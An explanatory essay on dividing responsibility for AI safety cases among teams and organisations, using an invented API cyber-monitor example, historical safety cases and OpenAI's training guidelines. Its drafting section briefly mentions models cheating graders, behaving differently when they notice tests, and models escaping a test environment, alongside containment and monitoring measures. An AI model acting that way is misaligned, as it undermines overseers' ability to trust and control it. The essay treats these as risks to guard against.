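# Who is responsible for what in an AI safety case

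## What a safety case is, and why "the company" is too coarse an answer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operating context. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades, usually before a decision on whether to build, license or operate something dangerous. AI companies have begun using them for their most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever has the power to decide, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

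The writer of a safety case has to explain why the test results mean that the risk is acceptable, and the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Test results alone are not enough, and neither is a checklist of good practice. A safety case also covers one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy on how it will test all its frontier models and what safeguards it will add.

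### A small example

Suppose a model developer, meaning the firm that trains a model, wants to sell access to a new model through an API, the interface by which other organisations' software sends it requests. The developer is worried about cyberattacks. A very small safety case for the release might look like this:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The chance that API access leads to a cyberattack killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year. |
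| Supporting claim about ability | The model cannot carry out such an attack unless a skilled person directs it. |
| Supporting claim about monitoring | When a skilled person tries, an automatic monitor raises an alert, and a member of staff reads it within an hour and can suspend the account. |
| Evidence | A report on tests in which the model attacked practice networks with its safeguards off, and the log of a drill in which staff posed as attackers. |
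| Assumption | API customers pass on an identifier for each end user, so that the monitor can connect one person's requests. |
| Defeater | The drill took place on a weekday afternoon, so the log shows nothing about how long an alert waits at night. |

A claim is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold. Here the two supporting claims are that unskilled people cannot use the model for a serious attack, and that staff stop the skilled people who try. Together they should imply the top claim. An assumption is something the writers take as given, often about how another party will behave. Here it is about the API customers, the organisations that build their own products on the model. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument, and the writers must either answer it or weaken the claim.

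The numerical threshold comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who offer it only to show the format. No drill or test report could establish such a small probability by itself, so a real case would need much more support under each claim. Their sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people wrap around a model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case, so someone has to monitor them.

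### Where the method comes from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, firms in industries such as energy and transport had mostly assured safety by following detailed design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that a firm could follow every rule without working out whether the whole installation was safe. Safety cases made the firm responsible for working that out.

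Offshore oil shows the change most clearly. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha production platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994) explained that the operators were the "duty holders", who had to produce the case, and that after November 1995 it would be an offence to run an installation without one that the regulator had approved. The law now assigned responsibility for the safety case, though still to a company.

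Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well they work, partly because such evidence is hard to produce when disasters are rare. Practitioners mostly think safety cases help. Critics argue that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review, and that an inadequate one gives false comfort.

The method reached AI developers quickly. Feakins and colleagues trace it to two 2024 papers, one by Joshua Clymer and co-authors and one by Buhl and co-authors. In the same year the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation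 before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which fairly describes where the industry stands. Three days earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, by the AI researcher Cotra (2026), had observed that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

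Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, think AI safety cases also leave out part of the original approach, because most of them argue from tests on a finished model at release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one late step in showing this. If an AI safety case starts at release, the people who chose the training data and method are not responsible for keeping any of its claims true, although their choices may have shaped what the model can do more than any later safeguard did.

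### Four senses of "responsible"

Before anyone can divide a safety case among several parties, the word "responsible" needs some care, because people use it for at least four different things. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, take the distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Role responsibility is a matter of whose job something is. It covers the tasks and duties that come with a position.
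- Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission contributed to an outcome.
- Legal responsibility means liability: a court or regulator can make the party pay, obey an order or accept punishment.
- Moral responsibility belongs to whoever deserves blame for the outcome, or praise.

The four can fall to different parties, as they did after a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the record of the person's path with each change, so it could not predict the collision in time. Uber had deactivated an automated braking system and did little to check that its safety drivers were paying attention. The safety driver in the car, whose role was to watch the road and take over when needed, was distracted.

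Causal responsibility was therefore shared among the driver, the company, the software, the pedestrian and the weak regulation of the time, according to Ryan and colleagues. Criminal liability fell only on the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil claim out of court. The software can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility. Ryan and colleagues hold the driver accountable for poor monitoring, but they point out that failures elsewhere had made the job harder. Safety researchers use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs that other people's work produced.

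Rules can also deliberately give a role to one party and the legal responsibility to another. Britain's offshore rules provide for an independent competent person, an outside checker within the operator's verification scheme. The regulator, HSE, states in its guidance, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, that this checker has no duties under the regulations. The operator or owner has the duty to make the scheme work.

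Someone writing a safety case is mainly concerned with role responsibility, because causal contribution and blame become clear only after something has gone wrong. In practice, the writer aims to give every claim a claim owner, meaning a named person or team that must keep the claim true and has the power to do so.

### Why "the developer" may name nobody

In the style companies tend to use, the monitoring claim from the small example would read, "The developer ensures that staff review every alert within an hour." This sounds complete, but suppose three teams read it.

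The safety researchers built the monitor. They consider their work done once it catches enough of the test attacks, and they believe the product team runs it after launch, like any other feature. The product team turns the model into a service and is responsible for its launch, use and revenue. Its members believe the security team reads the alerts, because that team already has people on call at night. The security team watches for intruders in the company's own network. Its members believe alerts about customers go back to the safety researchers, the only people who can interpret them.

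None of these beliefs is foolish, but together they leave nobody reading the alert at three in the morning. The drill would not have exposed the gap, because it was held on a weekday afternoon, when the researchers were at their desks and answered the alerts out of curiosity.

Treating a firm as non-unitary means expecting this sort of thing and looking for it. People in a company know different things. In the example, the researchers know how often the monitor misses an attack, the product team knows how many customers complain about wrongful suspensions, and only the security team knows who is awake on a Sunday night. Anyone judging whether the claim is true needs all of this information, but no single team has all of it.

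The teams also have different incentives. Every suspended account costs the product team some revenue. Monitoring also uses computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra load at 20% during development, and a research group with a fixed allocation could easily see that as experiments it can't run. OpenAI seems to accept that the incentives need correcting. Its September 2026 guidelines make safety part of performance reviews and make the senior leaders in charge of a training run directly answerable for its safety case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

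Different people at an AI company can stop different things. A researcher can retrain the monitor but perhaps not suspend a paying customer. A security engineer can cut off network access but not cancel a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its safety framework at the time, split decisions among three groups. Internal leaders recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. "OpenAI decided" could refer to any of the three. Who is responsible may also change as a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026 treated research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff or systems) and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards, and there is no reason to assume that the same people run all of them.

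Something similar has happened with a real safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was only a year or two old. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described his inquiry's finding that the military had outsourced the whole document to the aircraft's manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a slide presentation.

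The inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, adds that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among them. BAE Systems nevertheless gave the Ministry of Defence's project team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, the impression that the work was complete. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* records that the inquiry found significant failures at all three organisations. As with the three teams in the invented company, a hazard that several organisations had some reason to deal with stayed open because nobody had to close it. The parallel is imperfect, since BAE Systems misled the others and nobody in the invented company did. Haddon-Cave recommended that the military write its safety cases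 in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty, even in principle, of determining who is responsible for an outcome when many people contribute to it. Ryan and colleagues respond with a set of prompts, adapted from older methods of hazard analysis, for reviewers to apply to each task. Reviewers check whether nobody has the task, whether two parties have duplicated it, perhaps in conflicting ways, and whether it has gone to someone who is unsuited to it or has too much else to do. The unread alert is an example of a missing task. If the company fixed that by putting a product manager in charge of suspensions, and the manager's bonus depended on revenue, the task would have an owner but probably an unsuitable one. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that no established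 method exists for this kind of analysis, and they tried theirs on only two examples.

### The parties to the case

Which parties belong on the list depends on where the writer draws the system's boundary. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes how safety engineers see this choice. A boundary drawn too tightly leaves some risks out of the argument, while one drawn too widely makes the designer answer for things that nobody on the project controls. For AI, the boundary runs through a long chain of organisations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, distinguishes developers, services that host and run models, deployers and users, and proposes that governments require each of them to secure the systems it controls. A developer can assign claims to its own staff, but for everyone else it can mostly just make assumptions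 and try to check them.

Inside the developer, the parties are:

- research teams, who train and test the model
- the product team
- safety and security staff
- executives
- the board of directors

Outside it are:

- API customers, whom laws often call deployers
- end users, who give the finished system its instructions
- people who host or alter open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download
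- external reviewers, who examine the safety case or its evidence
- regulators and standards bodies
- affected third parties, whom the system can harm although they never built, bought or used it

The pedestrian in Tempe was an affected third party. Ryan and colleagues left the pedestrian out of their diagram of the crash because their model was built from tasks, and the pedestrian had no task in running the car. They listed including such people as a problem for later work.

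## Listing the actors and comparing their incentives and exposure

Someone writing a safety case can make the list of parties more useful by turning it into a table that records five things about each actor: what it decides, what it knows, what it gains if the release goes ahead, what it loses if harm occurs, and what it can stop. The writer can draft the table alone, but the people listed in it should then correct it. In the invented company, three teams were wrong about who read the alerts, so a table drafted by any one of them would have repeated that team's mistake.

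### Which actors get a row

The policy proposals that OpenAI published on 21 October 2026 are a good starting point for the supply chain. They divide it into developers, hosting services (which OpenAI calls inference providers), deployers and users. Deployers are the organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. Hosting services need their own row because the company that runs a model may not be the company that trained it. A developer can rent machines from a cloud company or let the cloud company sell access to the model. In both cases, the cloud company can switch the machines off and may hold the most complete logs. OpenAI treats the developer as one group, so the writer still has to split that row into teams.

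*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) lists more actors, including data providers, compute providers and "model adapters", who retrain a model for a particular task. It warns that the lines between these actors are often blurry. A safety case doesn't need a row for every actor. A reasonable rule is to add a row for any party that knows something, or can stop something, that no other row covers.

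Sources use the word "deployer" for different actors. In the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, so a bank that buys a loan-screening tool is a deployer. In OpenAI's wording, the bank is closer to a user, and the deployer is the firm that sold it the tool. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the Act's usage unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts a model for a specific use. If a row is headed only "deployer", two companies could each think it describes the other.

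One organisation may also need two rows. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the Act's definitions. It treats a provider as the deployer too when the harm comes from how the provider handled data users gave it, for example by leaking it.

### A filled-in table

The table below is for the invented company from the small example, which wants to sell API access to a model that might help with cyberattacks. The entries are illustrative and would differ for another company.

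| Actor | Decides | Knows | Gains from going ahead | Loses if harm occurs | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Training data and method | What the model did in tests, and what nobody had time to test | Recognition, and computing time for the next model | Reputation, perhaps the project | A training run, but not a launch |
| Product team | Launch date, price, default settings, who gets access | Who the customers are and what they complain about | Revenue, and bonuses that depend on it | Customers, perhaps jobs | The service, or one customer's account |
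| Safety team | How the monitor works and what triggers an alert | How often the monitor misses a test attack | Little directly | Credibility, and it may take the blame | Nothing alone, though it can refuse to recommend the launch |
| API customer | What to build, which tools the model can use, who may sign up | Its own users and setting, but few of the model's weaknesses | A product it could not build alone | Its own customers, and possibly a lawsuit | Its product, or one user's account |
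| End user | The task and the instructions | What the request is really for | Cheap, fast work | Money or data, or liberty if the user is an attacker | Only their own use |
| Affected third party | Nothing about the system | Its own defences, and later the damage | Usually nothing | Data, services, in the worst case lives | Nothing at the source |
| Compute or inference provider | Whom to serve and which logs to keep | Who pays, and the volume and timing of traffic | Fees | Some fees and some reputation | Everything, by switching off the machines |

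A full table would have further rows for the security team, executives, the board, outside reviewers and regulators.

The affected third party could be a hospital whose records an attacker encrypts. It has the most to lose but can only stop an attack by defending its own network. The compute provider has much less to lose and more power to intervene, but switching off the machines also cuts off every honest customer. It will rarely do this on a suspicion, and it sees too little of the content to have much more than a suspicion.

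Within the developer, gains and losses come at different times. Revenue starts on launch day, but a serious attack might come a year later, if at all, and by then the product manager who chose the date may have changed jobs. If the company pays its staff partly in shares, even the safety team, which looks the most disinterested, gains from a successful launch. Writers should include this in the table even if it is awkward.

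Most people in the end user's row want the product to work, but a few are the attackers that the safety case is about. It is better to give attackers their own row, because the developer can sign an agreement with its customers but not with attackers.

The knowledge column is probably the hardest to fill in accurately, because nobody in the chain has a complete picture, as Reed and colleagues conclude. They describe developers as knowing their models' limitations and common failures, but not how people will use the models. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm happens. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of a weakness that someone found further up the chain.

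They give three reasons why the knowledge doesn't pass between companies. Companies keep it confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when two companies' components are combined. Suppose the invented company tests its model without a network scanner, and a customer connects one. The developer never tested the combination, and the customer has no reason to think it needed testing.

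Companies can also have a reason not to look for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a regulated firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim it did not know about a problem, whereas a firm that monitors carefully loses that excuse and acquires a duty to intervene. A blank in the knowledge column may therefore be there because someone preferred not to know, and the writer should find out what it would take to fill it.

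### What 272 experts thought

A table like this contains one writer's judgements about one release. For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, and can change their minds. This one ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons and cyberattacks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

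The experts assessed seven types of actor: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and affected stakeholders (roughly, affected third parties). For each risk, they rated how responsible each actor was for addressing it and how vulnerable each was to it.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

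- Obligation is the extent to which the actor should lead efforts to address the risk.
- Capability is the extent to which it has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
- Causal influence is the extent to which it causes or contributes to the harm.

This is broader than role responsibility, the sense that matters most for a claim owner. Vulnerability combined how much an actor depends on or deals with AI systems with how badly the harm would affect it.

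Both scales ran from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "primarily responsible" or "extremely vulnerable". General-purpose developers and governance actors had median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders had only 2 to 3 because, as one expert wrote, they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Users and affected stakeholders had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. Developers typically had 3 to 4, since they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage but not most of the direct harm. Infrastructure providers, who supply computing power, cloud services or data, had about 2.

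Saeri and colleagues infer a moral hazard, in which one party takes risks and others bear much of the harm. A developer that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability bears the expense itself and may fall behind its rivals, while society at large benefits. Aviation and medicine are similar in that the public is most vulnerable, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for prevention. But those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability to make the responsible parties act, and for AI such mechanisms are new or missing. Saeri and colleagues also worry that developers under competitive pressure will press governments for weaker rules, and that the two groups the experts held most responsible would then both fail to prevent harm.

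I'd put more weight on the argument about competition than on the ratings here.

The ratings alone don't establish a moral hazard, because the experts gave developers a median vulnerability of 3 to 4, which means they thought developers had quite a lot to lose. Infrastructure providers fit the pattern of low exposure better, but the experts disagreed about what these providers should do. Writing about discrimination by AI systems, one expert thought nobody could hold them responsible without giving up customers' privacy. Another thought them highly responsible, because they control which models and checking tools are available, and at what price. The compute provider in the table faces the same difficulty, since it could learn more about misuse only by looking at its customers' data.

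The study records opinions, and more data would not settle all of them. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreements about responsibility largely concern values, such as how much weight to give a distant cause. The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than most. Only nine reported working at frontier AI companies.

For a safety case, a bigger limit is that the study treats each developer as a single actor. From a rating of 5, the writer can learn that the company should do a great deal, but not whether the product team or the security team should read the alerts. The experts also gave one overall rating for responsibility, without separating who could act from who should. A claim owner needs both the duty and the power to act, so a high rating alone doesn't make someone a suitable owner.

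The ratings are still useful for spotting suspicious allocations of responsibility. If a safety case leaves an important task to end users or the public, it relies on the people the experts considered most exposed and among the least responsible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns of a related problem in software, where providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users. This can undermine safety when the users have no practical control over the risk.

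### Tracing tasks from one actor to another

The actor table shows what each party could do, but not how one party's work affects another's. Ryan and colleagues use a diagram to show these effects. Its basic statement is "Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The diagram also includes resources, such as a dataset or a warning, that one actor produces and another uses.

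Their worked example is a tool they were developing themselves for patients with type 2 diabetes. It takes a patient's recent test data and predicts whether the risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, is high or low over the next six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and treats it as a second opinion. The tool also lists the features that influenced it most, such as body mass index. The method goes as follows:

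1. List the actors who use the system and those who develop it. Here they include the clinician, the patient, the clinical staff who keep records, the AI developer, the suppliers of software tools and two British health bodies, one of which approves medical devices while the other issues clinical guidelines. The AI tool counts as an actor as well, because it performs tasks.
2. List the tasks and resources involved in using the system. The clinician has the prediction, the explanation, the patient's records and the conversation with the patient.
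3. Work back from these to the development tasks behind them. The prediction depends on training, which depends on software tools from many suppliers and on a database that staff at different clinics built up over many years.
4. Label each relationship and draw the diagram. An actor may have a task, use a resource, or be subordinate to another actor.
5. Go through every task and resource with the prompts, which Ryan and colleagues call guidewords and which also include "insufficient" and "late". For each plausible fault, work out whom it would affect, then add a task to prevent or reduce the harm and give that task to someone.

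Drawing the diagram exposed one gap before the guidewords were applied. The diagram had a box for good practice in AI development but no actor to put beside it, because there was no established AI-specific guidance for medical devices.

Applying the word "insufficient" then showed that nobody knew how good the software tools were, and nobody had the task of checking. A bug in a tool could survive development, change a prediction and mislead the clinician. The tools would be hard to check because they are often general-purpose libraries not designed for safety-critical use, and the developer may not have access to the source code. Ryan and colleagues added the task of assessing the tools. They also gave the AI developer the task of checking the training data, since the AI might do badly on kinds of patients that the database doesn't cover well.

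Most of the remedies for wrong predictions fell to the clinician, who should talk to the patient, use the explanation and put clinical expertise first. Each remedy is sensible by itself, but together they could lengthen consultations and overload the clinician, who ends up compensating for the shortcomings of other people's work. The explanation might not help much, because some features could have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low.

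Safety cases for AI models can easily overload one person in the same way. Human review is a convenient answer to almost any weakness in a monitor, and in the invented company the reviewer would always be the same security engineer on the night shift. Adding up the tasks in that engineer's row would show whether one person can do them all within the hour.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Ryan and colleagues analysed their own system, and their only evidence that they found the right problems is expert and peer review. A real accident would be a better test, but as they say, nobody could ethically arrange one.

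Whoever lists the actors must also decide how far back to trace. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises laws such as the AI Act for following an action from provider to deployer to human overseer, but not back through the many people whose decisions shaped the model's judgement. The diabetes diagram goes further back, but some of its boxes stand for an unknown number of unnamed people. With a frontier model, the chain would soon reach people who wrote something online years ago and don't know they contributed. A safety case can reasonably stop at the last actor who can still change something. For training data, that is usually the research team that selects and filters it.

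### Testing the finished table

Once the actors and their tasks are clear, the writer can make a table with a name beside each claim and assumption. The table passes if every claim has one owner who can make it true and every party has accepted the assumptions made about it.

Each job needs a named owner before release. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends recording these owners in a "responsibility matrix" so that nobody has to work out who was responsible after an incident. Its list of jobs runs from model design and data to incident response, redress for users and notifying regulators. Writers thinking mainly about launch day could easily forget the jobs that begin only after something has gone wrong.

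The monitoring claim from the small example shows why the test requires one owner with enough power. The security team has staff on duty at night to read the alerts, but only the product team can suspend a paying customer. Making the two teams joint owners would bring back the original confusion. The company could instead give the security team authority to suspend accounts, or split the claim in two and give each part its own owner.

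Only a specific party can accept responsibility. *Whose Risks Count?* is designed to classify past incidents, but its categories can also be used to check this. It records whether a source names a party, describes a specific one without naming it, or gives only a category such as "scammers". A named organisation can sign an agreement, but "API customers" is a category, so the developer needs an answer from each customer.

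Attackers and affected third parties will not accept responsibilities that a safety case assigns to them. Suppose the safety case assumes that hospitals install a security update within a week of a warning. No hospital has agreed to this, and no team at the developer can make them do it. The developer could collect evidence on how quickly hospitals update their systems and include the delay in its risk estimate. If the evidence is poor, the developer has to weaken the top claim or add a safeguard that it controls.

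Here is a row that fails, for the assumption that lets the monitor connect one person's requests:

| Assumption | Owner on record | Able to make it true? | Accepted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request reaches the monitor with an identifier for the end user who sent it | A named API customer | No. The customer attaches the identifier, but its requests pass through an inference provider whose software removes it. | No. The requirement appears in the developer's online documentation, and nobody asked the customer to agree. | Fails |

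The row names a real organisation, but as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues about ownership records, naming a downstream company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. In this case the customer did what the documentation asked, but the identifier disappears in the inference provider's layer. The monitor then treats one attacker's two hundred requests as coming from two hundred unrelated people.

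The developer can fix the row by splitting it. The customer agrees in its contract to give each end user a separate identifier, and the inference provider agrees to pass the identifiers on unchanged. The product team owns a new claim, that the API rejects any request without an identifier. The team can make that claim true by itself. If the inference provider dropped the identifiers by mistake, the error would now show up as many rejected requests.

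The check would not catch a customer who gives all its users the same identifier, so the safety case still depends partly on the customer's promise. The product team also has a reason to switch the check off, because it loses revenue on every rejected request. Someone outside that team, perhaps on the safety team, should be able to see whether the check is running and how many requests it rejects.

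## Assigning roles inside the firm: who writes, challenges, approves and stops

A developer can give orders to its own staff, whereas it has to bargain with customers and can only study hospitals. The problem is that any employee who checks the safety case works for the company that wants to release the model, and may report to the same manager as the people who wrote it.

A company drafts, challenges, approves and monitors a safety case, and withdraws it if a claim fails. The invented company could reasonably divide these five steps as follows.

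| Step | Who should hold the role | Who should not | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The research team leads, and every other team writes the claims it will own | A contractor, or the safety team alone | The authors need to know the system and be able to change it |
| Challenge | A safety researcher with a different manager from the authors | An author, or anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date | People rarely look hard for reasons to delay their own project |
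| Approval | One executive who answers for the decision, with a veto for the head of safety | The product team | Delay costs the product team more than most accidents would |
| Monitoring | One on-call security engineer, who can suspend an account or pause a training run | Several teams jointly | Each team may expect another to act |
| Withdrawal | The head of safety, on a report from anyone | The claim owner alone | The owner may be embarrassed by the failure |

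### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large firms separate these jobs with a model called three lines of defence. The people who run the business also manage the risks they create; in an AI company, these are the research and product teams. Specialists in risk, safety or compliance advise them, set limits and check their work. Internal auditors check everyone else and report to the board, so no manager can suppress their findings. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which did much to spread the model, renamed it the Three Lines Model in 2020.

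In the hypothetical company, the product team would make sure the API keeps rejecting requests that lack a user identifier. The safety team would monitor the number of rejections. An auditor might pick a Sunday in March and check who read the alerts that night.

The product team is in charge of some risks because only it can change the default settings or the list of customers, so only it can keep some claims true. If the safety team formally owned those claims, product managers could treat safety as another department's work. But the product team is biased because it gains from a launch, and the specialists have to correct for this bias. They can do so only if they have the time and the authority to hold up a launch.

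Launch pressure at OpenAI seems to have been strong. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees raised security concerns months before the company's models got out of a test environment. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The company replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

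OpenAI's management has described the same pace as its former employees, whose criticism may be exaggerated. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical commentary, quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly". On a schedule like that, a product manager could undermine a safety review without hiding anything from the safety team, just by scheduling it for the day before the announced launch date.

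In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and compliance officers lacked the standing to challenge the staff who brought in the money. An AI company could copy the whole structure and still have the same problem if its safety staff can comment on a launch but not delay it.

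### The roles in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns a similar division into a commitment. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to allocate four responsibilities for severe risks:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body, which supervises how the company manages the risks.
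- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers under them.
- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance belongs to internal auditors or an equivalent, with outside reviewers where appropriate. They tell the oversight body whether the arrangements are adequate.

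The Code treats a company that follows this pattern as having met the commitment, but companies may meet it in other ways. Smaller firms have lighter versions of the pattern. The ban on combining support and monitoring with research is the most useful detail for someone assigning roles, because it rules out an appointment that firms may be tempted to make.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code, and it also serves as the framework that California's frontier AI law requires. Its short section on allocating responsibility mostly names legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board of directors oversees severe risks for EU purposes. The section refers readers to an appendix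 of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who governs deployment.

Of the Code's four responsibilities, the section assigns only oversight to a named post. A regulator needs a company name to impose a fine, but the names OpenAI OpCo LLC and its Irish sister company are much less useful to someone looking for a claim owner, who must be a person able to read an alert. In Hart's terms, introduced earlier, the section assigns legal responsibility and leaves role responsibility to other documents.

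Elsewhere in the framework, the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, inform the written justification for accepting a risk. The legal department manages updates to the framework. But the passage on accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards, states only that a model "may be approved", without naming an approver. The document is a summary, so OpenAI may have filled these gaps in the full version it keeps for regulators, but an outside reader cannot use the summary to check who holds each role.

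### Drafting

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training safety cases go further, because they assign work to people. They cover one kind of decision, whether to start or continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. 卜 lists three technical subjects that the safety case has to cover:

- Alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. The company reviews training data by machine and by hand, and adjusts the graders that score the model's work. AI agents look for faulty training tasks and repair them, so that the model cannot earn a high score by cheating. Staff also track whether the model notices that it is in a test and changes its behaviour.
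- Containment, meaning the barriers around the place where the model runs. Staff secure both the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the research systems that host it. They keep attacking these barriers to find weaknesses, and they store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Live monitoring. The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, and staff have a deadline for responding to each priority alert.

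No single team could write all this accurately. In most companies the researchers would know about the graders, the security engineers about the sandbox and the safety team about the monitors. The research team should still lead the drafting, because most of the remedies involve changing how the company trains the model. If the researchers find while writing that they can't support a claim, they can change the training run the same week.

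Safety staff can contribute more by teaching the method and writing the claims about their own monitors than by writing the whole safety case. They are better at this kind of argument than the researchers, and probably less optimistic, so they would write a better document. But the researchers could ignore it, much as the crews who flew the Nimrod knew nothing of its safety case.

A run's senior leaders, such as the research head or a vice president, are accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. They must lose more from a weak safety case than from a late model, or they will have an incentive to put speed ahead of safety. A leader whose rating drops after every incident also has a reason not to record incidents. It would be safer to reward leaders whose teams find and report problems early, even when the reports look bad.

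### Challenge

Once the safety case is complete, the guidelines call for a dissent report. Its author looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond.

Who writes the report matters a great deal, but the Chinese phrase in 卜's account can mean either "another team member" or "a member of another team". Someone from the training team would understand the run but would have the same manager and deadline as the authors. Someone from another team would need longer to learn the details, but could write a damaging report without spending the next year working beside the people it criticizes. A company adopting the idea should choose someone from another team and allow the extra time.

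In the invented company, the dissent report might begin with the drill, which took place on a weekday afternoon. Its author might estimate that an alert on a Sunday night would wait six hours. The training team could respond with a staff rota, but a rota shows only who should be awake, so a proper answer would be a second drill at three in the morning.

As described, the guidelines require the training team to answer the dissent, but nobody has to find the answer adequate. The executives who review the safety case should therefore read the dissent and the answer in full, including the dissenter's estimate of the risk. If the training team summarizes the dissent for them, the objections will probably sound milder than they were.

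Assigning someone to dissent has an advantage over inviting staff to speak up. Employees who volunteer objections may look disloyal, whereas someone assigned to object will look idle if they report none. But a dissent written after the safety case is complete comes late, because the company has already booked computing time and may have given customers a date. A safety researcher could comment on early drafts, and a different person could write the formal dissent, since anyone who helped improve the argument will be inclined to defend it.

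### Approval: several vetoes or one owner

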